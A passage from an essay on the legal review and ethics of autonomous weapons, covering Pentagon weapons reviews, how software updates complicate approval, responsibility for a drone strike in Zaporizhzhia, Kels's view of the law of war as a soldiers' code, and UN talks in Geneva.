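The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could aim it at a particular military target. The balloon bombs that Japan released toward North America in the Second World War fail the last test because they landed wherever the wind carried them.

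Kels's test for whether a weapon is immoral in itself is narrower than the legal test, because it depends only on what the weapon's makers designed it to do. A weapon can be indiscriminate even if its designers meant it to target soldiers, and a badly trained targeting system is more likely to be indiscriminate by accident than by design. Kels evidently recognizes the problem, since he says in his essay on drones that nuclear weapons cannot accurately distinguish combatants from others.

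Critics say some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to pass legal review, and they doubt that software can recognize a fighter who is out of the battle because he is wounded, sick or unconscious. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the critics describe the weapons inaccurately. A reviewer who shared the paper's focus on how people use a weapon could approve one with restrictions. For example, a system that often confuses buses with troop carriers might be lawful against warships far out at sea, where there are no buses. The restriction only helps if the commanders who later receive the weapon know about and obey it.

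A one-time review also depends on the weapon staying the same. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that recognizes tanks in open desert. Six months later, the manufacturer sends an update that lets it recognize military trucks, and the army moves it to a city in winter. The airframe and warhead have not changed, but the approval rests on tests of different software in a different place. If the drone also learns from its own missions, two drones from the same factory may behave differently. The enemy can also change the conditions the drone faces by painting decoys or parking beside civilian vehicles.

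Directive 3000.09 deals with part of this by requiring new tests after changes to a system. Armed forces could also switch off learning in the field and submit every update that affects targeting for another legal review. Small updates are harder to handle, because reviewing every patch would be slow, yet many seemingly trivial patches can together change a weapon a great deal. No treaty specifies how much software has to change before the result counts as a new weapon.

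Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed" once a system is in the field. That is an overstatement for some faults, which software updates can fix, but it is right about others. If the designers left out any way to call off an attack, better training for the operators will not add one.

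Lawyers will also have to advise on each use of an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that uncertainty in targeting was one of the most debated topics at a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and engineers. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* (2019) expects competition with other powers to push commanders into giving weapons more decisions. It concludes that legal advice during operations will be essential and that human lawyers will need AI to keep up. AI might work for checking a strike against a list of protected sites. If software also weighs the expected civilian deaths, a commander could end up relying on one program to choose the target and another to judge whether the strike is legal.

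Kels has written that judge advocates try to stay well inside the legal limit. In a weapons review, the same habit would mean approving a system only for conditions somewhat easier than those in which it passed its tests. His emphasis on use also implies that a review alone can never be enough, because a weapon that passes may still be wrong to use on a particular street.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

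A drone strike reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. The deaths alone do not show whether a person or a program chose the target, or whether the attack was unlawful. Both questions depend on which functions the drone performed autonomously.

If a pilot steered the drone by video until it hit, the judgment was his, and the case is legally the same as the drone strikes that Kels defended. Jamming often cuts the video link near the target, so some drones can follow a target on their own once the pilot has marked it. A person still selected that target, so the drone would not be an autonomous weapon unless its software switched to something else. If the software chose the target from the start, the human judgment was in the orders that set where the drone would search, for how long and for what. An investigator would want to know whether the officer who gave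 those orders had reason to expect civilians there.

A pilot who saw civilians and attacked them committed a war crime. A commander who knew that the drone could not recognize civilians and sent it over a residential street anyway very probably did too. If the commander had reliable test results and good reason to think the area was empty, he would be hard to convict, and his state would have to answer for the deaths. Investigators may not be able to tell which of these happened. The drone's records could show when the link failed and what the software identified, but they may have burned with the drone or be in the hands of the side that launched it.

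A legal review could have caught software that often mistook civilian cars for military ones, as well as the lack of any way to abort. It could not have caught false intelligence, a pilot who wanted to kill civilians or an update installed the week before.

Applying Kels's test for drones would mean asking whether this drone was at least as discriminating as the alternative, perhaps a piloted drone or an artillery shell. That question is useful to an officer choosing between them, but it is the wrong one if he had no need to attack at all. Kels would also answer it without regard to who started the war, so Russian and Ukrainian crews that launched the same drone on the same information would have to meet the same standard.

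### What a soldiers' code leaves out

Kels's central claim is that soldiers internalize the law of war as a code of honor. In 2012 he described it as rules "by warriors for warriors", and in a 2016 post he added that soldiers did more than professors or statesmen to develop it. The same post cites Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army lawyer, on how the law protects soldiers from the moral damage of killing. These arguments presuppose someone who can care about being honorable. Engineers can program an autonomous weapon to hold fire near a hospital, but the weapon can't care about acting honorably.

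This is a reason to keep people in the decision to kill, since otherwise nobody who holds the code is applying it. It is also a reason to hold the human user responsible, because he is the one the code binds. On the first point Kels is close to Human Rights Watch, despite his quarrels with human rights lawyers, because a soldier who has internalized the code may refuse a criminal order. But he has not said in print how near to the attack the person making the decision must be. A supporter of autonomous weapons could accept his whole account and still argue that only the commander who activates the weapon needs to hold the code.

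The code can also permit too much. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that even perfect compliance with the law of war is compatible with wrongful killing "on a massive scale". In his 2016 reply to Kels, Haque gave the example of a sleeping fighter, whom soldiers may legally kill even if they could easily capture him. Soldiers sometimes spare such enemies, out of mercy or because a prisoner is useful. A swarm of drones programmed to apply only the legal rule would kill everyone asleep in a barracks. Kels could reply that rules of engagement can demand more restraint than the law does, and that programmers can build those rules into a weapon. Restraint would then depend entirely on those rules, since no soldier could decide to show more.

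### The Geneva talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2013. The talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That year governments asked their expert group in Geneva only to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

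In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules but again left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States has favored a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Kels's writings suggest that a nonbinding agreement could still affect American troops through Pentagon policy, which already requires them to follow the law of war in operations where it may not legally apply. That effect would last only as long as the policy did, and the Pentagon can rewrite policies such as Directive 3000.09 without asking any other government.
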